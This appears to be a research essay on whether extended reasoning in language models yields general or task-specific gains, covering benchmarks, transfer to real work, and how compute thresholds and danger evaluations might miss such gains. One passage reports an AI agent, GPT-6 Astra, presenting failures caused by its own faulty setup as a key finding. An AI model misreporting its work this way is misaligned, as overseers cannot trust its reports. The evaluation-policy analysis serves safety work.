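Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, compared reasoning and non-reasoning versions of two models on problems from programming contests. Medalists from such contests labelled 584 problems by topic. The models received ratings on the scale that the contest site Codeforces uses for people:

chance of solving = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400))

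Here r is the model's rating and d is the problem's difficulty. This is an item response model in which every problem has the same discrimination. An extra 400 rating points multiplies the odds of success by ten, an increase of 2.3 logits. The difficulties come from human contestants, so reasoning models did not influence the calibration and it could not mask their effect, whereas in GIM it might.

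Gains varied widely by topic. DeepSeek-R1 outscored DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart, by nearly 1,400 rating points in combinatorics (counting arrangements) and by about 700 on segment trees, a way of organizing data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained about 500 points on data structures with reasoning turned on. On game theory, DeepSeek's gain was close to its lowest and Claude's rating fell. Zheng and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps most on problems that call for systematic derivation or well-known techniques, and least on those that depend on sudden insight.

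The exact sizes are less reliable than the pattern, partly because there were only 27 game theory problems. No model solved any problem in the hardest tier, and Claude solved 1.4% of the medium tier in either mode. When a model solves almost nothing in a topic, its rating there depends heavily on the rating method's starting assumption. DeepSeek's two models also differ in training, so only the Claude pair isolates the effect of reasoning at inference time.

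Reasoning helped least with insight in programming, while "intuitive" problems were among the biggest gainers in GIM. These similar labels cover different kinds of problems. In GIM, "intuitive" is associated with everyday physical situations and the order of events, which a model can work through in steps. The programming problems depend on whether a contestant spots the pattern. Category names are therefore a poor basis for predictions, and it would be better to rate each problem directly for how much written steps should help.

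Smaller studies also found cases where reasoning hardly helped. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested operations on individual characters, such as finding the longest string. Reasoning made no real difference for Gemma 4 31B, the model that gained a full logit on GIM. Given one worked example, Qwen3.6-27B scored slightly lower with reasoning (88.6%) than without it (89.9%). However, scores on many of the tasks were already near the maximum, so reasoning had little room to improve them.

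In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), three models predicted how particular people had answered a survey, and reasoning changed their accuracy by no more than two percentage points. But people's answers may be nearly impossible to predict beyond a certain point, in which case even a much more capable model would not do better. So the lack of a gain counts against the general view only on tasks where more capable models are known to score higher.

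*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) shows why comparisons should use the same weights. It measured a conversational quality it calls warm restraint, and reasoning models scored much worse than separately trained chat models. But when the experimenters switched reasoning on and off in 11 models, none scored significantly worse with reasoning on, and three scored better. This means the original gap came from differences between the models rather than from reasoning.

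### Designing a decisive test

A good test would give the same questions to the same models with reasoning off and on, and analyze the change on each question. Pairing simplifies the arithmetic. A model's general level and the question's difficulty affect both scores equally, as does any lasting strength the model has on that particular question, so all of these cancel when the analyst subtracts one log-odds from the other. What remains has the same form as the equation for IQ gains:

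gain = loading × rise in the model's ability + extra shift for the question

Each model's ability may rise by a different amount. Once the analyst has checked that the loadings are equal in both conditions, invariance requires the extra shift to be zero for every question.

The loadings have to be estimated from non-reasoning models only, because otherwise they can absorb part of the effect, as in the example with problems A and B. GIM's leaderboard has four configurations with reasoning off, far too few to estimate loadings for 820 problems. A new study would need dozens, preferably including models that never had reasoning training, since that training might alter a model's profile even when reasoning is off. The analyst would then hold the loadings fixed and use them to predict the gains.

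Not every model has a clean switch between reasoning and non-reasoning modes. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) notes that the lowest setting of Gemini 3 Flash still allows a little reasoning. Open models are easier to control. In Qwen3, the prompts for the two modes differ only by an empty block where the reasoning would go. For models without a clean switch, recording the number of tokens would help.

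The choice of questions matters at least as much as the choice of models. The battery should include recall and perception questions with high loadings, as well as long but routine problems with low loadings, so that the general and strategy views predict different gains. Raters who have not seen the results should judge how much written steps would help on each question. A benchmark's name may not describe everything its questions test. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026), a method for auditing benchmarks one question at a time, gives the example of a social bias question that also requires the model to keep track of which of two people is which.

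Floor and ceiling effects can produce false differences. Althoubi first found that taking a majority vote over eight attempts helped non-reasoning models three times as much as reasoning models on MATH-500. But the reasoning models were already near the ceiling, and both groups gained about a quarter of the improvement still available to them. Using log-odds reduces this problem, except when a model is always right or always wrong. The test should therefore use questions that models sometimes get right and sometimes get wrong in both conditions, with several attempts at each question.

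Experimenters should select those questions in a separate trial run. If they pick questions because a model did badly on them and then reuse those scores as the baseline, some of the apparent improvement will be regression to the mean. They should also correct for guessing, and analyze failed runs twice, once as missing and once as wrong.

The models need to come from enough independent families, since several sizes of Qwen3 count as little more than one observation. An extra shift would go in the same direction in all of five unrelated families 6% of the time by chance alone, and in all of six families 3% of the time. Lin recommends special corrections when there are few clusters (here, model families), because the usual formulas then make results look more certain than they are.

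Finally, the test needs a control condition. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard found that translating questions alone changed their loadings considerably, so a difference between reasoning off and on might reflect general instability. Running the questions twice with reasoning off, in two different wordings, would show how much the loadings and difficulties vary without any change in reasoning.

Some of this could start with existing data, since Althoubi has released the graded answer and length of all 74,944 responses, enough to try the method on individual questions. But the data set includes only one model family with a reasoning switch, Qwen3, and few questions that test only recall or perception. It could therefore show whether the gains are uneven within Qwen3, but not whether the result holds for reasoning models in general.

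### How to read the possible results

If gains were proportional to the loadings on every kind of question, including recall and perception, the result would support the general view, whose prediction could easily have been wrong. Strategy would explain little of the gains, unless proponents of the strategy view could identify a strategy that improves recall.

If scores rose sharply on multi-step questions but not at all on recall and perception, most of the improvement would be a strategy gain. The Qwen3 results already partly fit this pattern, with large gains in mathematics and small ones in science and academic subjects.

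A mixed result seems most likely from the GIM data. The test would then show that a single rise in ability cannot explain the gains, but an analyst would still have to judge how much of them is general and how much is specific. Adding a little to every model's rise in ability and subtracting a matching amount from every question's extra shift would give the same predictions, so the division depends on which questions serve as anchors. Recall questions are a reasonable choice because we have independent reason to think that written steps do not affect them, but the analyst should report how the answer changes with other anchors.

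Turning reasoning on might also change the loadings more than the control condition does. The questions would then measure a different mix of abilities in the two modes, and no single figure could express how much a model had gained. The comparison of Estonian IQ data failed in the same way, before anyone could examine the intercepts.

Results could also differ between model families. If one company's models improved mainly in mathematics and another's mainly in planning, the cause would more likely be what each company trained them on than anything inherent in long reasoning. Whether the gains reflect general capability or strategy would then have to be answered separately for each family, and a new model's profile would need its own test.

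## Whether the gains carry over to new tasks and real work

A general gain should appear even on tasks that nobody trained for, whereas a strategy gain should appear only where the strategy fits. A new task can distinguish between the two only if it differs in kind from the old ones. For example, a habit of checking each step, learned on mathematics, should also help with an unfamiliar tax return, which has steps to check, but much less with counting the keys in a photograph.

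Intelligence researchers use outcomes outside the test, such as school grades and performance at work, for the same purpose. Suppose coaching raises some pupils' IQ scores by ten points. The gain was probably more than skill at the test if they later earn grades typical of their new scores, but probably not if their grades remain typical of their old ones. Flynn applied this check informally when he argued that a real rise in intelligence should have produced a cultural renaissance.

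The equivalent for AI would be to compare how well two models do real work when both have the same benchmark score, but one reached it by reasoning at length and the other with little reasoning. Most studies of real work test each model at only one thinking level. They can show whether benchmark scores predict useful work, but not whether a point gained through reasoning predicts as much useful work as a point gained another way.

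### Easy questions in text and images

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) does compare thinking levels within the same models. Its benchmark has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 sets of four, each with one original and three close variants. Four people tried each original without tools, and a set stayed in only if at least three answered the original correctly. At least one model on a trial panel also had to fail each question.

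The main score is the chance that a model gets all sixteen attempts at a set of questions right, four per question. This standard is so severe that a model with an independent 98% chance of being right on each attempt would meet it only 72% of the time.

The table shows this score for four kinds of task. The second column gives the average gain across the 18 main models, in percentage points, from the low thinking level to the highest tested. The other columns give results for two models whose low figure involves no reasoning tokens.

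| Kind of task | Average gain, 18 models | Gemini 4 Argon, without reasoning and at high | Gemini 3.6 Flash, without reasoning and at high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and algorithms | 23 | 48% and 87% | 2% and 70% |
| Reasoning and language | 17 | 53% and 89% | 6% and 49% |
| Spatial and positional | 15 | 53% and 72% | 5% and 35% |
| Vision | 4 | 67% and 67% | 15% and 29% |

Extra reasoning helped about six times as much with mathematics and algorithms as with vision. Eight of the 18 models scored slightly lower on vision at their highest reasoning level than at their lowest, though most of those differences could be due to chance. Ceiling effects don't explain the contrast, since Gemini 4 Argon still had room to improve on vision, and none of its vision score came from reasoning.

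More capable models tend to do better on vision tasks. Even with every model at its low reasoning level, vision scores ranged from 1% to 84%. If more reasoning raised general capability, it would be expected to raise vision scores too, but it raised them only a little.

Two OpenAI models can be compared at nearly equal scores, much as described above. GPT-6.2 Astra at its low level used an average of 14 reasoning tokens per question and scored 74% overall. The older GPT-6.1 Terra, at the highest level tested, used 622 and scored 76%. The newer model did worse than the older one on mathematics and algorithms (57% to 87%) but better on vision (84% to 71%). If the totals measured one general ability, the two models should have had similar results on each kind of task. Google's models show a similar pattern. Gemini 4 Carbon at low scored below Gemini 3.8 Flash at high in mathematics (55% to 77%)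 but above it in vision (67% to 42%).

These crossings hold on any scale. The models in each pair also differ in their training, so the crossings aren't purely an effect of reasoning. But they show that longer reasoning can make up for weaker training on some tasks and hardly at all on others.

A supporter of the general view might reply that vision is an unfair test. The reply has some merit, because 73% of all wrong answers were errors of visual perception, and reasoning cannot recover a detail that never reached the part of the model that reasons. But it also narrows the claim from improvement on almost any intellectual task to improvement on tasks where the model already has the information it needs.

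Within that narrower range, the results support the general view better. Scores rose on average in every subcategory, including pragmatic reasoning, which requires a model to grasp sarcasm or an implied request. Pragmatic reasoning gained 11 points over three sets of questions and logical deduction gained 30 over two, but these are far too few sets for a firm ranking. Following constraints gained 28 points over 13 sets, although constraints problems had gained least in GIM. The word "constraints" evidently means different things in the two benchmarks, so neither figure alone shows how much reasoning helps with rules.

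Kelly and colleagues also separate questions a model can solve at least once from those it can solve every time. Given four attempts at each question, Gemini 4 Carbon solved 95.6% at least once at the low level and 97.0% at the high level. The share it would get right on all four attempts rose much more, from 84.4% to 93.8%. This resembles the finding that reasoning training mostly makes models more reliable on problems they could already solve.

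The resemblance ends when reasoning is turned off. Without reasoning, Gemini 3.6 Flash solved 71% of the questions in four attempts, while at the high level it solved 84% in a single attempt, so repeated attempts did not make up for the lack of reasoning. The low level gave 78% of the improvement in the main score between no reasoning and high.

The exam has clear strengths as a test of transfer. The researchers wrote new questions and kept about 80% of them private, and 16 of the 18 models came out after question collection ended, so familiarity with the questions is unlikely to explain the scores. But many of the text tasks, such as sorting lists and manipulating symbols, resemble the problems used in reasoning training because a program can check the answers. The questions are also a sample of what models get wrong, which may not be typical of what people ask them.

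### Work at Epoch AI

As an outside criterion, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The score is the share of a task's requirements that the model's work meets, judged by the standard for employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model.

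In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were about equal on both the work tasks, where each averaged 65%, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, where they scored 164 and 166. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, shows that the overall index hid some differences, since Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone.

A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the successors of both earlier models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six met the standard for employees on any task.

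GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Fable 5.2, which had scored 174 on the index, so it was well above its predecessor's 166. Yet it averaged 65% at work, the same as its predecessor. If the tasks and grading are comparable between the two rounds, a similar rise on the index came with a large improvement in this work for one company's model and none for the other's.

That is a good reason to doubt that points on the index carry over to work at a fixed rate. It is weak evidence about reasoning, because the tests only compare models with one another. The 17 points could come from differences in training data, how each company taught its model to use tools, or how each model uses its reasoning. There are also so few kinds of task that one or two on which Fable 5.2 happens to be strong could account for much of the gap.

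The mistakes tell us more about what long reasoning leaves out. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Checking each step of the analysis might not have caught this, because the error was in the choice of setup and the interpretation of the result. Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that require judgement.

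This fits the strategy view that training aimed at problems with checkable answers helps most with problems of that kind. It also fits a simpler explanation, that open-ended tasks are harder. To test which explanation is right, Epoch AI could give one model the same tasks at a low and a high thinking level and have graders score the work without knowing which level produced it. If the gain is general, the research plans and graphics should improve about as much as the improvement in benchmark scores predicts.

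### Other tests of paid work

A different set of tasks can reverse the order of the models. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as law, finance and chip design, but judged it poor at software engineering. Fable 5.2 came out ahead on Epoch AI's tasks. Both sets are reasonable samples of professional work, so whether a model is "better at real work" depends on the kind of work. Psychologists have the same difficulty when a test predicts school grades and job performance to different degrees.

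Progress on paid work has nevertheless been fast. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent completes a real freelance project, such as an architectural drawing or a video, to a standard a paying client would accept. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best rate was 2.5% at the benchmark's release and has since risen to 15.8%, scored by Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3%.

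These projects are very different from contest mathematics, and human evaluators judge them against a professional's work, so the rise is evidence of progress outside the fields where programs can check answers. But the two rates come from different models, and the newer ones also had better scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. Nobody can tell from these rates how much of the rise came from longer reasoning.

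In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three such benchmarks, the Remote Labor Index, GDPval (which measures knowledge work) and APEX-Agents. They expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores on all three rise. But they point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score would not mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

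### Predicting economic scores from other benchmarks

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, asked whether one general score predicts performance on economically valuable tasks as well as a more detailed profile does. The data come from Artificial Analysis' leaderboard on 6 July 2026. Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid work or tasks in which a model uses tools over many steps. The other eight cover abilities such as academic knowledge, scientific coding and following instructions.

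The researcher set aside one economic benchmark and predicted its scores from the remaining eleven. One prediction used a model's average on those eleven, and another used its position on three factors extracted from them. The researcher re-estimated the factors for each group of models held back for testing, so the scores being predicted could not influence the predictions.

The simple average explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores. The three factors explained 81%, removing about a sixth of the squared error left by the average. With the linear methods that predicted best, this improvement is small but unlikely to be due to chance. With methods based on decision trees, which predicted less well overall, the simple average predicted better than the three factors.

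A model's general ability therefore predicts its score on economic tasks fairly well, as the general view would expect. Using three factors improves the prediction slightly, which suggests that the average leaves something out. But the three factors also improved predictions for most of the other eight benchmarks, so the gain is not specific to economic tasks.

This agreement follows partly from the test's design. When one economic benchmark is hidden, the other three stay among the eleven predictors. Release date and model size alone explained 46% of the variation, because newer models tend to be better at everything. The hidden scores are also benchmark scores, so the study has no outside criterion in the psychologist's sense. It can show that GDPval scores agree with the rest of the leaderboard, but clients might judge the work differently.

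Zhu compares models rather than thinking levels, although the leaderboard lists some models at several levels. Scores could correlate highly among models even if reasoning gains do not transfer, just as general intelligence accounted for most of the differences within each generation but not for the rise between generations. An obvious extension would be to test whether, when the thinking level goes up, a model's gain on the other benchmarks predicts its gain on the economic ones. That would need more complete data, because only 96 entries have scores on all twelve benchmarks. Keeping one entry per model leaves 89, so there are very few pairs from the same model.

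### Knowledge and reasoning in scientific work

A model could fail at a scientific task because it lacks the facts or because it reasons badly with them. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, measured these two causes separately. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B in more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific domains, with tasks ranging from routine molecular simulations to identifying the ions in a chemical sample.

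For each domain, the researchers wrote one set of questions about knowledge and another about reasoning. They used item response theory to turn the answers into two ability estimates for each model in each domain. A second statistical model used these estimates, the task's domain and scope, and the agent's scaffold to predict whether an agent would succeed at the actual task.

Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation that the prediction explained, and domain and scope for 30.1%. The scaffold accounted for only 1.5%. Knowledge can have contributed at most about 27%, which is what these shares leave over. (The paper's abstract credits the 41.4% to the base model as a whole, but the results section ties it to reasoning ability.)

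So scores on short reasoning questions did predict success in long scientific tasks, as we would expect if the gains were general. It is less clear how far this carries over, because the questions and the task were both about circuits. The result doesn't show that better reasoning in mathematics would help in a laboratory. Three models are also a very small sample. GPT-4o does not reason at length while the other two can, so inference-time reasoning may be part of what separated their abilities, but the experiment didn't vary the thinking level and so can't isolate its effect.

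The records of how the agents worked fit the general view less well. If reasoning consists of habits that are useful everywhere, such as checking results and abandoning bad ideas, these habits should appear in science too. Yet the agents failed to use evidence they had gathered in 68% of the runs analyzed, and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%. They reasoned in much the same way whether the task was a routine procedure or an open investigation. These percentages are approximate because Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models studied, did the labelling. All three models are well behind the best of late 2026, which may have better habits.

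Another experiment gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run. On some routine tasks, one or two steps raised the success rate above its usual level. In chemical analysis and in identifying molecules from their spectra, agents improved only when they received almost the whole solution. By contrast, on the mathematics problems of Bachmann and colleagues, as little as a fifth of a stronger model's reasoning could be enough. The right start in mathematics may determine most of what follows, whereas an investigation requires new decisions each time evidence comes in. If that is right, skill at long derivations will only partly carry over to research.

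### Unfamiliar games and unsolved problems

The strongest evidence for broad transfer comes from tasks designed or guaranteed to be new. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in an unfamiliar interactive environment that it has to explore and work out, so memorized answers would be of little use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9%, and the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. However, developers can prepare a model for a known style of puzzle, and the result compares GPT-6 Astra with other models and with people, not with itself at a lower thinking level.

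An unsolved mathematical problem is a stronger test, because no one has the answer. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, that he had found with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain software that checks every step of a proof, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In September, OpenAI had published AI-assisted and formally verified work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations for fluid flow.

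Familiarity with a test cannot explain these results. Claude helped settle the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to do for more than a century and a half. It may have read every paper on the hypothesis, but none of them contained a proof. The results also rule out the most dismissive form of the strategy view, on which long reasoning only helps a model recite solutions that people have already written down.

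It is harder to judge how much this supports the general view, because the solved problems are in mathematics, where the strategy view also predicts the largest gains. Mathematical problems take many steps, and a computer can check them, so a project can keep the one attempt in a thousand that works and discard the rest. A proof therefore shows that a system can reach a solution at least once, but the system may still be unreliable on other tasks. For instance, even at its highest thinking level, Claude Fable 5.2 met the sixteen-attempt standard on only 62% of the easy vision questions in Kelly and colleagues' exam.

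We also can't tell from the proofs how much of the achievement came from inference-time reasoning. Long working was certainly necessary, since the version for the computer ran to 17 million lines and no model could have produced such a proof in an immediate answer. The base model also had to have learned a great deal of mathematics, and human guidance contributed too. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of how he steered the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end.

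A more direct test would compare thinking levels on unsolved problems. Researchers could give one model open problems from several fields, keep the tools the same, and split the same total number of tokens into either many short attempts or a few long ones. If the long attempts solved problems that the short ones never did, long reasoning would have added something that repeated attempts could not. To show that this gain was general, the test would have to include problems outside mathematics, where experts rather than a proof checker would judge the solutions.

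## What each answer implies for capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a safety policy or law imposes further safeguards or obligations. The danger a model poses depends on what it can do with as much reasoning as its users can pay for. A gain from strategy therefore counts fully toward the threshold on any task where the strategy works.

The difference between general and strategy gains matters when testers have to judge abilities they haven't tested. In a hypothetical attack, a model has to make a plan, recall technical facts and interpret photographs of the results. With reasoning off, it succeeds at these stages 40%, 60% and 50% of the time. If the stages are independent, it completes the whole attack 12% of the time. Testers then turn reasoning on but test only the planning, where success rises to 85%.

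If recall and interpretation gained as much as planning did in log-odds (the general case), the attack now succeeds 71% of the time. If they gained half as much (the mixed case), it succeeds 52% of the time, and if they gained nothing (the strategy case), 26%. A policy with a threshold at 50% would require safeguards in the first two cases but not the third, although the testers saw the same result in all three.

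People can also supply what a model lacks. An attacker who owns a good textbook and can interpret the photographs himself needs only the plan from the model, so his chance rises from 40% to 85% whichever answer is right.

Laws, company policies and recent proposals rely on four kinds of measure: the computation used in training, tests of specific dangerous abilities, a composite index of benchmark scores, and predictive loss, which is how badly a base model predicts text. Some require more assumptions than others about what a model can do, so they go wrong in different ways.

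| Measure | If gains are general | If gains are strategy | If gains are mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Misses a gain in every ability, which a lower limit could correct | Misses large gains on multi-step tasks, and no single limit suits all abilities | A lower limit corrects the shared part, but multi-step tasks need tests |
| Tests of specific dangers | Results on a few tasks predict gains on the others | Each ability needs its own test with long reasoning | Other tasks give a rough forecast, least reliable for multi-step tasks |
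| Composite index | A rise means progress on nearly every ability | A rise may come only from the kinds of task most common in the index | A rise overstates some gains and understates others |
| Predictive loss | Every ability can keep rising under a limit | A limit restrains recall much more than multi-step problem solving | Every ability can rise somewhat, multi-step problem solving most |

### Training compute

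The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both set thresholds by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the EU's law, a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ operations "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities", and its developer must assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission can also place a smaller model under the same duties on other grounds, such as its benchmark results. SB 53 covers models above 10²⁶ operations and expressly counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so training a model to reason adds to its total. Neither law counts the computation a model uses to reason once it is deployed.

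*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends the measure as "indicative of a model's loss, capabilities, and risks". A developer can also calculate it before training begins. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, objected that laws of this kind largely assume that more advanced models will come from more pretraining, while companies were already turning to inference-time reasoning.

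A rough calculation shows how much such limits could miss. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 come from the same base model and score 133.1 and 139.7 on Epoch AI's index. The best score among non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year, so R1's additional 6.6 points equal about 13 months of progress. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year, according to *Training Compute Thresholds*, so in 13 months it would grow by a factor of 4.6. If the gain is general, a reasoning model trained with about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations would be as capable as a non-reasoning model at California's limit. The true figure is probably lower, because better algorithms contributed to those 13 months of progress, and compute alone would have had to grow by a factor of more than 4.6 to produce it.

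If the gain reflects strategy, lowering the limit doesn't solve the problem. In contest mathematics, turning on reasoning improved the smaller Qwen3 model's performance far more than a fourfold increase in size did. In academic subjects, it helped only about twice as much as the increase in size. A limit low enough to account for the gain in contest mathematics would also apply to many models that are unremarkable at everything else.

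The existing limits may also miss capable models because algorithms are improving. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and warned that a limit of 10²⁶ could miss capable models, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has recommended a limit of 10²⁵ since June.

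On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that McCandlish's figure includes reinforcement learning, and worries about proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. A reply points out that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more. The disclosure is a good argument for a lower limit, but it doesn't separate reasoning from other advances in algorithms or show whether the gains that the limit misses are general.

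Training compute remains useful as a first filter because regulators can apply it before anyone has tested the model, but it is a poor way to decide which safeguards a model needs.

### Tests of specific dangers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have built their safety frameworks largely around particular dangers, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, for example, set its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the same people could have done without the model. Google DeepMind calls such thresholds "critical capability levels".

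Wording like OpenAI's suits reasoning models well because it concerns what people can achieve with a model, regardless of how the model helps them. Under such wording, a strategy that helps a novice make a pathogen counts as much as a rise in general ability.

Testers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they still have to infer the risk from substitutes, such as questions about laboratory methods or a harmless procedure of similar difficulty. If gains are general, improvement on a substitute shows roughly how much performance on the dangerous task has improved, after allowing for the two tasks' loadings. If gains come from strategy, the substitute must also resemble the dangerous task in its number of steps and its mixture of recall, planning and perception.

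Turning on reasoning might hardly change a model's score on a quiz about the properties of pathogens, even though the model has become much better at working out why an experiment failed. Evaluators who relied on the quiz would then have false reassurance. A programming test could instead overstate the gain, because the score might improve far more than the model's ability to interpret a photograph of a culture dish. Extra reasoning helped little with images in Kelly and colleagues' exam of easy questions.

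Frameworks also cover only the dangers that were anticipated when they were written. On the general view, a large gain on the listed abilities is also a warning about unlisted ones. On the strategy view, an unlisted ability can improve sharply while the listed ones barely change, particularly if it involves many steps with clear feedback along the way. Developers who hold the strategy view therefore need a broader set of tests, while those who hold the general view can put more resources into a few very good ones.

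### How much reasoning to allow in a test

Tests at a model's default thinking level can miss dangers that appear at higher ones. Gemma 4 31B moved up twenty places on GIM's leaderboard when testers turned reasoning on, with no change to the model. Tests should therefore use at least the highest level that customers can buy. If the developer plans to publish the weights, or if someone might steal them, even that level is too low, because people who run a model on their own computers can let it reason for longer.

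Testers often can't afford to give a model as many tokens per attempt as a determined attacker would. Suppose ten million tokens cost $100. Someone planning a serious crime could easily afford one attempt of that length, but the thousand attempts needed for a careful test would cost $100,000. Testers then have to extrapolate from results at smaller budgets.

The strategy section's formula, in which the log-odds of success rise with the logarithm of the number of tokens, gives one way to estimate how often a model would succeed with more tokens. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task 10% of the time with 10,000 tokens and 20% of the time with 100,000. This tenfold increase in tokens adds about 0.8 to the log-odds. If each further tenfold increase adds as much, the model will succeed 36% of the time with a million tokens and 56% with ten million.

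The curve may flatten well before that. On GIM, GPT 5.4 Pro gained almost nothing from the last increase in its thinking level. Results at two budgets can't reveal flattening, so testers need at least three, spread as widely as is practical. Even then, a model may need a minimum amount of reasoning to succeed at a task at all, so scores of zero at small budgets are poor evidence of safety at large ones.

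An attacker might also do better with many short attempts. Ten independent attempts of 100,000 tokens each have a combined 89% chance of at least one success, whereas a single attempt of a million tokens has a 36% chance. This helps only an attacker who can tell which attempt succeeded, and telling is easy for a program that breaks into a computer but much harder for a plan that takes months in a laboratory. When success is easy to recognize, testers should measure the chance that at least one attempt works. When it is hard to recognize, the success rate of a single attempt is the better guide.

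If gains reflect general capability, testers could estimate the gain on a dangerous task by measuring the rise in general ability on cheap public benchmarks and multiplying it by the task's loading on that ability. If they reflect strategy, testers would need to measure how each ability changes with more reasoning and plot a separate curve for each. The GIM results support measuring separate curves, since spatial problems gained most from the first increase in reasoning and among the least from the next.

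### Safety margins and retesting

Developers can allow for gains they haven't yet measured by acting before a model reaches the threshold. Suppose the threshold is a 50% success rate on a dangerous task, which is zero in log-odds. A developer might allow 0.8 for a tenfold larger budget, 0.4 for better inference methods before the next test, and 0.5 for measurement error. These allowances are invented. They total 1.7, so the developer should introduce safeguards once the success rate reaches about 15%, a log-odds of −1.7. Adding the allowances in full is cautious, because the developer is unlikely to need all three at once.

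If gains are general, the developer can use the same margin for future reasoning gains on every danger, adjusted for loadings. If gains reflect strategy, a uniform margin is too wide for recall and may be too narrow for long multi-step tasks. The developer would then do better to ask people who know each task how much extra reasoning could help, and set each margin accordingly.

Developers can improve inference methods without new training, for example by allowing longer chains of thought, connecting a model to better tools, or having several copies check one another's work. None of this changes the model's training compute or predictive loss, so neither measure would trigger a new test. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 partly addressed this problem by requiring a new assessment once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated.

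Retesting on a fixed timetable is simple, but a better method can appear within a week. A developer could also rerun a small set of tasks whenever its tools or reasoning limits change, and repeat the full tests if the gain is larger than its margin allows for. Almost any varied set of tasks would do if gains reflect general capability, but if they reflect strategy, the set needs at least one task that closely resembles each danger.

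Developers who publish a model's weights can't withdraw the model after a bad result, so their margins have to cover years of improvements by other people.

### An index and its slope

Anthropic tracks how quickly its models are improving with a composite index called AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, AECI first appeared in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the developer's technical report on the model's abilities and risks. Unofficial notes on that card, titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, list the index among the evaluations for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The companion notes, *Epoch AI*, report that it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and warn that its scores are not directly comparable with those of the public index.

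The slope matters because a company whose AI is speeding up its own research should see its models improve faster. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Anthropic's figures, reports that the company's three unreleased models of August, September and November 2026 scored 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3. That is a rise of 10.5 points in three months, which would be 42 points over a year. But three scores cannot establish a trend, particularly as the models may differ in size and purpose.

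Reasoning can also produce a false alarm. If an index has been rising by 6 points a year and a developer adds reasoning that raises it by another 6.6 points at once, it rises by 12.6 points that year. That is about twice its usual pace, although research hasn't sped up. The next year, the index rises by 6 points again.

If the gain is general, an alarm set off by this jump gives a false signal about the speed of research but correctly indicates that the model has become more capable at almost everything. If the gain is strategy, the alarm may also be misleading about most abilities. It could still be a useful warning about AI research, which involves a lot of programming and mathematics, where reasoning seems to help most. A narrow gain in these skills could speed up research more than a broad gain of the same size on the index.

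Developers could distinguish these cases by plotting the index twice, once with every model limited to the same number of tokens and once with each model at its best setting. If only the best-setting curve bends upwards, that would point to heavier use of reasoning. If both curves bend upwards, the models are also getting more out of the same number of tokens, which could come from better pretraining, better reasoning training or both. The errors in predicted benchmark scores would then help show whether the improvement was broad.

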